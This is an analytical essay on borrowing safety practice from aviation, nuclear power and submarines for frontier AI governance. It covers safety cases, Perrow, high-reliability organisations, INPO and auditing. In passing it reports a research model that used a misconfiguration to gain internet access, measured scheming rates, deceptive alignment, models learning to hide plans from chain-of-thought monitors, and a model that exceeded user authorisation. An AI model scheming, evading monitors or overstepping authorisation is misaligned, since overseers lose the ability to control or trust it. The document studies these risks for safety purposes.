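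The best-known failure involved the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaped fuel had most likely reached a very hot pipe. Fuel and hot pipes had been dangerously close together for decades.

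The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, produced a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 that should have revealed this danger. Haddon-Cave found that the work was careless and full of errors, and that it left about 40% of the listed hazards open. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a way to document what they already believed.

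A long record without accidents justifies less confidence than the Nimrod's safety assessors thought. By the rule of three, 300,000 flying hours without a fire show only, with 95% confidence, that fires happen less than once per 100,000 hours. The Nimrod's record was also unrepresentative, because it included more than a decade of flying before the Royal Air Force added air-to-air refuelling in 1982.

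Safety engineers call this kind of exercise "paper safety". Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that their writers would look for danger instead of reassurance. Feakins and colleagues report that authorities including the ministry have since considered risk cases and rejected them. They therefore object to an influential AI paper's recommendation that a risk case be reviewed alongside the safety case. The objection is weaker than it seems, because risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, whereas the AI paper recommends using both. It may still be useful to have someone argue that the system is dangerous when someone else is arguing that it is safe.

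### What AI researchers have borrowed

Since 2024, researchers have been trying to write safety cases for frontier AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, proposes that developers be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" here means that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the British government's AI Security Institute has published sketches of several.

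In a paper presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Feakins and colleagues say they think this work misunderstands the method. Its proponents justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power, but that justification no longer holds if AI developers adopt the name without any of the techniques.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object to the timing of AI safety cases. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they scrap the system. AI safety cases mostly come after a model exists and rely on tests having found nothing dangerous in it. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and firing a bird into it is only one of many checks. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case for a model to also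 cover earlier decisions, such as what to leave out of its training data.

They also find gaps in the arguments. In one published sketch, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The missing argument would have to explain why poor test results show that the model can't mount such an attack. That means showing that the tests cover the relevant skills, that the testers tried hard enough to bring them out, and that the model wasn't holding back.

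Feakins and colleagues read a paper by Hilton and colleagues on open problems with AI safety cases as implying that arguments about a developer's organisation and culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest the opposite, since a capable and poorly understood system depends more on the people who run it. They have a good point, because the company's case above would fail if its staff stopped checking the hidden accounts.

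The complaint about timing is fair, but harder to satisfy than those who make it suggest. An aircraft engineer can calculate how much a thicker spar will strengthen a wing, but a developer who removes documents about weapons from the training data has to test the finished model to find out what it knows. Early decisions can make an AI system safer, but much of the evidence that they did will still come from tests of the finished model.

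Feakins and colleagues offer a worked example for a frontier model. It has branches for two hazardous events: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Each branch covers development, deployment and monitoring afterwards. The evidence consists largely of placeholders, such as an "X%" reduction in harmful answers, so the example shows how to organise the argument but not that anyone could supply the numbers.

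The numbers matter because every safety case leaves some residual risk. British regulators expect risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the responsible person may stop when the burden of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. Feakins and colleagues mention a result in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reduced the rate of scheming (covertly working against the developer's intentions) from over 10% to under 1%, and they suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. This could be reasonable for a model that only drafts text, but an agent that performs 1,000 sensitive tasks a day would scheme in about five of them even at a rate of 0.5%. The rate in use may also differ from the rate measured in tests.

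Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that writing safety cases harms people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, collected throughout development. The Nimrod safety case supports both sides, since its writers were trying to confirm a conclusion, and a proper search for hazards would have exposed the danger.

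### Requiring a case before training

An AI model can do harm before anyone releases it. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model used a misconfiguration to get limited internet access. On 28 September the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

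Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes several defences in OpenAI's guidelines against safety that exists only on paper. Someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that may invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company must start its plan for pausing every affected run. The training system also pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge an urgent alert in time.

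The dissent is probably the best of these ideas, because it makes somebody responsible for finding defeaters. It serves much the same purpose as the risk case that the Ministry of Defence rejected. The vetoes help less if all the reviewers face the same pressure to keep up with competitors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff. He called the guidelines a good list to aim for, but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries was the reliance on listing risks, which can't cover a risk nobody thought of.

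OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, three days after publishing guidelines that it was still putting into practice. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that later that month two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Under the guidelines, a discovery of this kind can invalidate a safety case. The value of this rule therefore depends on whether the company will stop an expensive training run when the rule applies.

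The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it said would complement its safety cases, as Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

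Some of the evidence for these cases may be getting worse. OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Under the guidelines, automated graders shouldn't see this reasoning during training, because a model might then learn to hide its plans. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, warned that frontier models are nevertheless becoming harder to monitor. One of them had co-led OpenAI's safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they urged the company not to go ahead with developments that would make monitoring harder still while it relies on monitoring for safety.

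OpenAI, writing in its own defence, has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December. A developer therefore can't simply copy the monitoring section of its last safety case into the next one.

InfoCom reported on a proposal by OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, to extend the burden of proof to the whole industry. Before their models passed each set level of capability, companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

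The proposal would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that such scores are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the levels. In aviation, manufacturers submit their evidence to a regulator that can reject it. Without a similar authority, an AI company would be judging its own evidence.

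### Whether the method can reach an autonomous AI

Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, has argued for years that AI should adopt the practices of older engineering fields. In 2021 he said that people worried about extinction from AI were making one of the dumbest mistakes ever by rejecting those practices wholesale. In 2022 he proposed starting with hundreds of pages of specifications that set out how an AI should behave in each area of application and how much error is acceptable there.

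Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied with *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* in 2026. He had worked for over five years as a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a space probe that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He watched that work closely but doesn't claim to be an expert in it.

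By his account, such engineers know exactly what a device must do and in what conditions. A sensor might have to measure a quantity every few milliseconds, within fixed limits on noise and drift. The engineers also have a model that predicts the whole device's performance from the properties of its parts. They then test the device under vibration, vacuum, heat and radiation. Even if it passes, they compare many measurements with the model's predictions, because a mismatch may reveal something they left out.

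Byrnes then imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody could have given Bezos a specification in 1994 for running a cloud computing business, because such businesses didn't exist. An AI doing the same work would be valuable because it came up with things its owners couldn't have specified. Its developers would also lack a model that explained its behaviour, and they could only test it safely in conditions that differed from those it would later operate in.

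Byrnes still thinks developers would need a version of these practices for AGI. The space probe's instrument had to work the first time it reached the sun, and he thinks a powerful AGI would likewise have to make good decisions the first time it had a chance to seize power permanently. The engineers' methods are the only ones he knows that offer a reasonable hope of success at the first attempt. Developers might adapt them by specifying and testing the system's motives instead of its actions, but he admits that he doesn't know how to adapt them and says that nobody is close.

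Some of his readers replied that a specification needn't cover everything an AI does. One pointed to Leveson's methods, which start from the outcomes to prevent. If lightning would destroy a machine, its designers can require that it never be outside in a thunderstorm, without specifying the rest of its behaviour. Another reader said that the law already prohibits certain actions without prescribing how to run a company.

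Byrnes anticipated this, answering that nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys even the instruction not to break the law. An AI that follows the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is, while for one that reliably follows their spirit, a single line telling it not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages.

His answer is a sound objection to prohibitions that the AI has to enforce on itself, but a weaker one when something simpler enforces them. The company's database blocks large deletions whatever the agent intends, and one reader suggested a similar physical measure, a switch that cuts the power to a data centre. Engineers can specify and test a switch in the traditional way. They would still have to show that someone would use it in time and that the AI couldn't prevent them or move elsewhere first, which becomes harder as the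 AI gets more freedom to act.

Written specifications are also more useful for current systems than Byrnes allows when he says that the people working on them are wasting their time. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to Mowshowitz, the company found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. The testers could recognise the second fault because they had an idea of what counted as staying within authorisation. A specification gave the company a reason not to release the model, even though it hadn't made the model obey.

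In another reply, a reader suggested that engineers aim for reliability in narrow tasks, such as ensuring that a single response from a language model resists certain attacks 99.99% of the time. The reader compared this to vehicle engineering, which makes cars safer without solving every problem that cars cause.

Byrnes compares such a result to a car that works at low speed on a warm, dry indoor track. The car may fail at high speed on a wet road, and the number of successful indoor laps doesn't indicate how often it would. He distinguishes reliability, which is doing a particular thing in a particular situation, from robustness, which is continuing to do it when the situation changes. The rule of three has the same limitation, because its bound holds only for conditions like those of the trials.

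An agent that is reliable at each step can still be likely to make a mistake over a long task. If it takes 10,000 steps and each has an independent 0.01% chance of going wrong, it has about a 63% chance of making at least one mistake. Reliable components are still worth having, since with a 0.1% chance of error at each step, the agent would almost certainly make a mistake. But somebody has to show separately that the system can survive the mistakes that remain.

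A reader who had worked on high-reliability computer systems suggested a way to do that. Developers won't be running one AI chief executive, he argued, but a data centre full of copies. If 99.9% of them behave well, engineers can build a dependable whole from fallible parts, as societies build fairly reliable institutions out of unreliable people. Suppose three copies check every important action, and a bad action goes ahead only if at least two of them wrongly approve it. If each wrongly approves one bad action in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that a bad action goes ahead is

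3p² − 2p³ ≈ 0.000003

or about three in a million.

As with layers of protection, the result depends on whether the copies fail together. If only a tenth of their mistakes have a shared cause, the chance rises to about one in 10,000. Copies of one model have the same training and weights, so the fraction may be far higher. If the reader's 0.1% comes from occasional random slips in each copy, voting will catch most of them. If it comes from a rare situation in which every copy misbehaves, all three will approve the same bad action, and the company would do better with one copy and a database that can reject bad actions.

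## Organisations, incentives and outside oversight

A database that rejects bad actions protects customers only while the company keeps its checks on. Managers may want to raise the limit on deletions when it delays a launch, and the engineers who object may report to them. Since the 1980s, social scientists have disagreed about whether any organisation can run a hazardous technology for long without a serious accident. Researchers now apply arguments from both sides to AI.

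### Why some accidents are normal

Charles Perrow's theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he set out after studying Three Mile Island, classifies systems along two dimensions. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't readily see. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others, with little slack and no chance to pause.

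At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room went out, but this showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted before they worked out what was wrong.

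| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Post offices, most factories | Dams, railways |
| Complex interactions | Universities, research firms | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons |

Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled has to be managed in contradictory ways. Because it is complex, it needs people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling leaves no time to improvise, so it also needs central control and drilled responses. No organisation can fully provide both, so he called the resulting accidents normal, meaning that they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. He thought society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

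*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) applies the theory to AI and describes a related trade-off, in which decentralising a system loosens its coupling but makes it more complex, while centralising it does the reverse.

The theory is hard to refute because it gives no accident rate, so even 40 years without an accident at a plant would not contradict it. It also explains fewer disasters than its reputation suggests. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that Perrow, in his 1999 edition, attributed the Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl disasters to serious management failures and did not consider them inevitable.

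Perrow put research firms in the complex but loosely coupled group, and AI development partly belongs there. Its position depends on the activity.

| Activity | Interactions | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model on text | Complex: nobody can trace a behaviour to particular data | Loose: the developer can stop and restart |
| Training an agent that uses tools | Complex | Tighter: the agent may affect other computers before anyone stops it |
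| Updating a model that many products use | Complex: each product uses it differently | Tight: one fault reaches every customer at once |
| Publishing a model for download | Complex | Tight: the developer can't recall the copies |

AI companies can often choose how tightly coupled their systems are. The company with the coding agent loosened the coupling by having the database keep deleted records for 30 days, which gives staff time to find out what happened. Designers of a nuclear plant can't create that much time between a loss of coolant and a meltdown. Perrow's pessimism is therefore less justified for AI systems whose actions people can delay or reverse, and more justified for agents that companies allow to act freely on the internet.

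### Organisations that rarely have accidents

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, looked for organisations that had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory would suggest. They chose US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, which they called high-reliability organisations, and spent time inside them to see how they worked.

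An aircraft carrier launches and recovers jets on a short, crowded deck, with fuel and bombs nearby and a young crew that changes constantly. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described carrier flight operations in 1987. The Navy has a strict hierarchy, but during busy periods authority moves to whoever knows most about the immediate problem, and even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing. Several people listen to the same radio traffic and speak up when something sounds wrong. The psychologist Karl Weick, who worked with the group, told of a seaman who reported losing a tool on the deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The commander sent the airborne planes to land ashore and commended the seaman in a formal ceremony the next day.

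La Porte and Paula Consolini observed that when an air traffic controller had a heavy load, colleagues gathered behind the chair, without being told to, to watch for anything the controller missed. They left, also without orders, when the traffic eased. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarised the practices of such organisations as five habits. Staff treat small failures as signs of larger ones, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to front-line operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and defer to expertise over rank.

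These observations describe well how people catch errors, but they don't refute Perrow. Dulac, Marais and Leveson, who think Perrow is too pessimistic, also object to the high-reliability examples. Air traffic control is loosely coupled by design, because controllers keep aircraft far apart and can put arrivals in a holding pattern. Its good safety record may come as much from this spacing as from colleagues watching for each other's errors.

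Computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018) applied the idea to AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, arguing that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI together must function as a high-reliability organisation. For the company with the database, this would mean that even the newest engineer could stop the agent without asking permission, and that nobody would be punished for a false alarm. The company would also need staff who watched the agent's ordinary work closely enough to notice anything odd, which is difficult when it bought the agent to save them time.

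### Near misses with nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons. No accidental nuclear war had happened, which the high-reliability school could explain by good organisation and Perrow by luck. So Sagan searched military records for near misses and for evidence of what commanders had learned from them.

He found many, including two during the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape of a missile launch from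 Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they mistakenly reported that a missile was heading for Florida.

Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. The incidents came from interactions nobody had planned for. The organisations often learned little from them, because units hid their mistakes and commanders preferred to treat a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked. La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had misrepresented his group's position. He said the group had described how some organisations do unusually well and had never claimed that they could avoid every accident.

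The bear incident supports both views. Nobody foresaw that an intruder in Minnesota could trigger a fighter launch in Wisconsin, but the last safeguard was a person who noticed the mistake and improvised, as the Berkeley researchers would have hoped. Sagan's finding about learning is more worrying for AI companies, which also have commercial and legal reasons to keep quiet about incidents.

### How a warning becomes routine

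The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found what she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a departure from their own standards because nothing bad has followed from it. She found no manager who had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

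The design of the space shuttle's boosters allowed no damage to the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one. They analysed the damage, decided that enough rubber remained for safety, and kept flying. They then treated each later case of erosion as expected because it fell within their experience. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, argued that cold weather could stop the rings from sealing. By then the burden of proof had reversed, and people who urged caution had to show that the launch was unsafe (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*).

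The shuttle's 24 earlier flights without losing a crew were compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight, by the rule of three. The damaged rings from those flights were already evidence that the engineers had misunderstood the joint.

Success can also mislead people who drop a precaution. Suppose an AI company stops doing a review that would have prevented a serious incident in one release out of 50. The chance that its next ten releases all avoid such an incident is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The managers will probably conclude that the review was unnecessary, and may then drop others.

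The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explained in 1997 why such changes tend to go in one direction. He pictured an organisation's work as moving within three boundaries. Beyond one the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond another the staff can't cope with the workload, and beyond the third there is an accident. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy and staff push it away from overwork, so together they push it towards an accident. They feel pressure from the first two boundaries every day but may discover the third only by crossing it. Rasmussen wanted organisations to show people how close they were to that third boundary.

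Barkett and colleagues compare Challenger with Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, and identify four causes of drift: pressure to deliver, false assurance from past success, information that never reaches the people with authority, and overseers who lose their independence. The 737 MAX illustrates the last cause. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration, and the agency's managers overruled its engineers who raised concerns.

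They argue that all four causes are already present at AI companies. Each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next model, and the companies write, carry out and enforce the safety policies that are supposed to restrain them. The parallel is plausible, but it doesn't show how likely a disaster is. They picked the three disasters because each was thoroughly documented, and they acknowledge that the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. Many organisations presumably drift for years without an accident that anyone would study.

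### An authority that doesn't own the schedule

The US Navy has resisted drift in submarine safety for six decades. On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive with 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe joint burst and let in seawater. At its last overhaul, the shipyard had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 such joints with ultrasound, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. About 14% of those were below standard, which suggests that Thresher went to sea with some 400 substandard joints.

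The Navy created the SUBSAFE programme that December. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson attributes its success partly to its narrow aim of keeping water out and making sure that a flooded submarine can surface. For every part that matters to this aim, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning records or measurements that somebody else can check, rather than an engineer's opinion that the part is probably fine.

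SUBSAFE also divides power among three groups. The programme manager controls the money and the schedule, an independent technical authority decides which designs and repairs are acceptable, and a separate safety and quality organisation checks that the work complies. The manager may choose the cheapest acceptable option but can't choose one the technical authority considers unacceptable. On the Thresher, finishing the tests conflicted with leaving on time, but under SUBSAFE a submarine can't be certified without the required evidence.

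Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not certified under the Navy's SUBSAFE safety programme. At the old rate it would have lost about 20. Better designs and navigation account for some of the improvement. SUBSAFE also covers only the hazards it was designed for, which did not include the fire a shipyard worker set aboard USS Miami in dry dock in 2012. The Navy scrapped the submarine.

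No AI developer yet has a test for a model's intentions comparable to an ultrasound test, but the division of power doesn't depend on one. A technical authority could refuse to approve a release for lack of evidence, which would return the burden of proof to those who want to go ahead.

OpenAI's board has a safety committee that looks similar. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said in an interview in Fortune (2025) that it can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The committee became more independent in 2024, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, left it. But the three members besides Kolter also sat on OpenAI's board, and Kolter wouldn't say whether the committee had ever had to intervene. Its four members are part-time directors who depend largely on what the company tells them, whereas the Navy's technical authority has full-time engineers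 who take part in the work as it happens.

### Inspectors from rival companies

The American nuclear industry also uses peer inspection to keep standards up. In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes experienced staff from other companies to watch how people at each plant run the control room, maintain the equipment and train. The team assesses how well the plant works as well as whether it follows the rules. INPO then rates the plant and shares the rating with the heads of the other companies, but not with the public.

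INPO's main sanction is embarrassment in front of peers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds two others. INPO's inspections now influence the premiums that plants pay to the industry's mutual insurer, and federal regulators back INPO up. The sociologist Joseph Rees showed in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how much the regulators mattered. INPO had complained for years about poor management at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to close. INPO then wrote a scathing letter about the company's management, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

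Rival nuclear companies accepted inspection because an accident at one plant would hurt them all. David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California San Diego, told KPBS in *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* that the industry realised it was no better than its worst performer. An accident would turn the public against every reactor, and federal law required all operators to contribute to the cost if the damage exceeded the plant's insurance.

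Shared danger isn't enough to make companies take precautions without inspections. Suppose five companies would each lose 100 if any one of them had a disaster. A precaution costs a company 3 a year and lowers its chance of causing the disaster by one percentage point, which saves each of the five companies 1 on average.

| What the companies do | Cost to each company that takes the precaution | Saving to each of the five companies |
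|---|---|---|
| One takes the precaution | 3 | 1 |
| All five take it | 3 | 5 |

A company acting alone would lose 2, so it does nothing. If all five act, each gains 2. But any one of them could gain a further 2 by secretly stopping, since it would save 3 and lose only 1. The companies therefore have good reason to agree to act and to check on each other. The example leaves out harm to the public, and preventing that harm would justify the precaution even when the companies wouldn't choose it.

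American reactors ran at under 60% of capacity around 1980 and have run at over 90% in recent years, and there has been no further meltdown. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules and the companies gained experience. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin liner to hold in the coolant.

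### Copying INPO for AI

In September 2026, Victor proposed an INPO for AI in a Los Angeles Times article titled *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power*. He sits on INPO's advisory board, so he knows the institute well but isn't a neutral judge of it. He would start with a small consortium of large companies working in the United States and expand it later. The consortium could hire engineers who worry about AI and pay them enough to stay.

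Victor concedes several differences. Nuclear companies lend their experts to inspection teams, but AI companies won't want to lend key staff or reveal their secrets. Openly published models may need different treatment from closed ones. Self-regulation in other industries works partly because companies fear that the government will impose something worse, and he thinks the American government can no longer make that threat credible. He doubts that any AI incident so far has been bad enough to produce a serious system.

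Akhil Bhardwaj made a similar case a month later in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, published by Live Science. He also calls the largest AI companies hostages of one another, but his reason is partly different. If one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel they have to follow. This pressure weakens the comparison with nuclear power. A badly run reactor in Ohio threatened a utility in Georgia, but it did not take the utility's customers. Most American utilities had local monopolies in 1979 and could pass the cost of safety on in their rates.

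The oil industry has already tried to copy INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies create a similar safety institute. The commission warned that oil companies, unlike nuclear utilities, compete for business and guard their technology, and that the industry's main lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute, was too compromised to run the institute. The industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety within that lobby group in 2011. An AI consortium could also lack independence from industry lobbying if the companies design it themselves.

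Newcomers are also a problem, even for INPO. Membership is voluntary, and every operator used to join, but only one of nine new companies that hope to build reactors had done so, according to E&E News reporting cited in Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups*. The older companies joined after an accident that threatened their industry's survival, and the start-ups have not been through anything similar.

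*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, found that writers on domestic safety rules were fairly optimistic about adapting nuclear methods, but recognised that AI models are opaque and that their safety goals may be ambiguous. Ambiguous goals are a serious problem for inspectors. A reactor inspector knows what a well-run control room looks like, but AI experts still disagree about what a well-run training programme would look like, so peer inspectors may end up approving whatever most companies do.

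### What insiders and policies reveal

In October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In his three and a half years there, he had helped draft its main safety policy and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express (*OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*). He criticised the company's reliance on "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. This is close to the "fly-fix-fly" approach that the Air Force had to abandon for missiles.

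Robinson traced the practice to a culture of people who had succeeded through extreme confidence. In *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, Mint quotes him as saying that its approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". The Straits Times reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* that he wanted AI companies to use the safety expertise of other fields, with layers of safeguards and careful planning to keep an ordinary human error from leading to disaster. He also wanted new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before companies build much more capable systems.

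OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and it had done both that autumn. But stopping after something has gone wrong doesn't show that the company plans ahead, and is consistent with Robinson's description. His account is one person's view, written as he was leaving, though few people were better placed to see how the safety reports related to the launches. He wrote that he should have stayed and fought for change, but had found this nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*.

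Outsiders have tried to measure safety culture more systematically. The International Atomic Energy Agency assesses it at nuclear sites by examining leadership, training, reporting and the resources that go to safety, and *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggested requiring AI developers to earn a sufficient score from independent assessors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published policies of 12 developers, 8 of which got 10% or less on risk culture. These scores mainly show how little most companies had promised, since a company's habits may be better or worse than its documents suggest.

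On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House to police themselves through internal controls and outside examination of their systems. The accord is voluntary, and President Trump strongly opposes government regulation of AI, so it has no regulator behind it like the one that gave force to INPO's complaints about Peach Bottom.

An outside body with the power to certify would help even without new rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing deployed AI models under four kinds of regime, and finds self-regulation without an independent certifier the weakest. Three of the mechanisms can't work at all under that regime, because a certificate means little when a company issues it to itself. A consortium with accredited laboratories or independent auditors could do better.

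### Auditors and who checks them

In January 2026 Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing*, the most detailed proposal for outside auditing of AI companies. Auditors would get access to confidential information, including a model's internals, records of decisions and interviews with staff. They would examine the whole company, including its safety culture and the models it uses only in-house. They would check the company's claims and judge its practices against outside standards.

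The proposal defines four levels of assurance, according to how far the auditors have to trust the company.

| Level | What the auditors rely on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely what the company provides, usually about one system | The best current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More confidential access, and a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
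| 3 | Fewer assumptions still | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A level 1 audit would not catch a company that hid bad test results well. Companies often make small changes to their systems, so under the proposal, findings would expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stopped being true. Renewing a certificate after each significant change would be expensive, but without renewal the certificate could be out of date.

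Auditors' independence is hard to secure because the company being audited usually pays them and can hire another auditor the next year. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after auditors approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron. Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test AI systems and might gain from compulsory audits. This is a reason to examine the details, but people who had never tested a frontier model could hardly have written them.

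A legislature can make audits compulsory, and Illinois has an audit law for AI. The strength of such a law depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see, and whether a bad report can delay a release. If the company chooses the auditor and may release the model despite a bad report, the audit only provides information.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, goes further by proposing to put independent examiners inside AI companies, as the government does with big banks and nuclear plants. Federal agencies would first have six months to publish a scale of hazards and the safeguards each level requires. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed evaluators inside companies that September, but Victor objected that his version was not independent enough. Examiners based inside a company can observe decisions as managers make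 them, but they may also come to share the managers' views. The FAA's experience with Boeing shows that this is a serious risk.

### Whether competition rules these practices out

The practices that work in older industries took time to develop, in organisations that had the resources for them. No other organisation competes with the Navy to run its aircraft carriers, and INPO's founders mostly didn't compete for customers. Their technology also changed slowly enough for staff to learn how it behaved. An AI company replaces its main product within months, and a competitor may gain from any delay. In the example of the five companies, a sixth that refused to join could take business from the others and raise the cost of the precaution from 3 to 6. That would exceed the 5 they gain from it, so their agreement would collapse.

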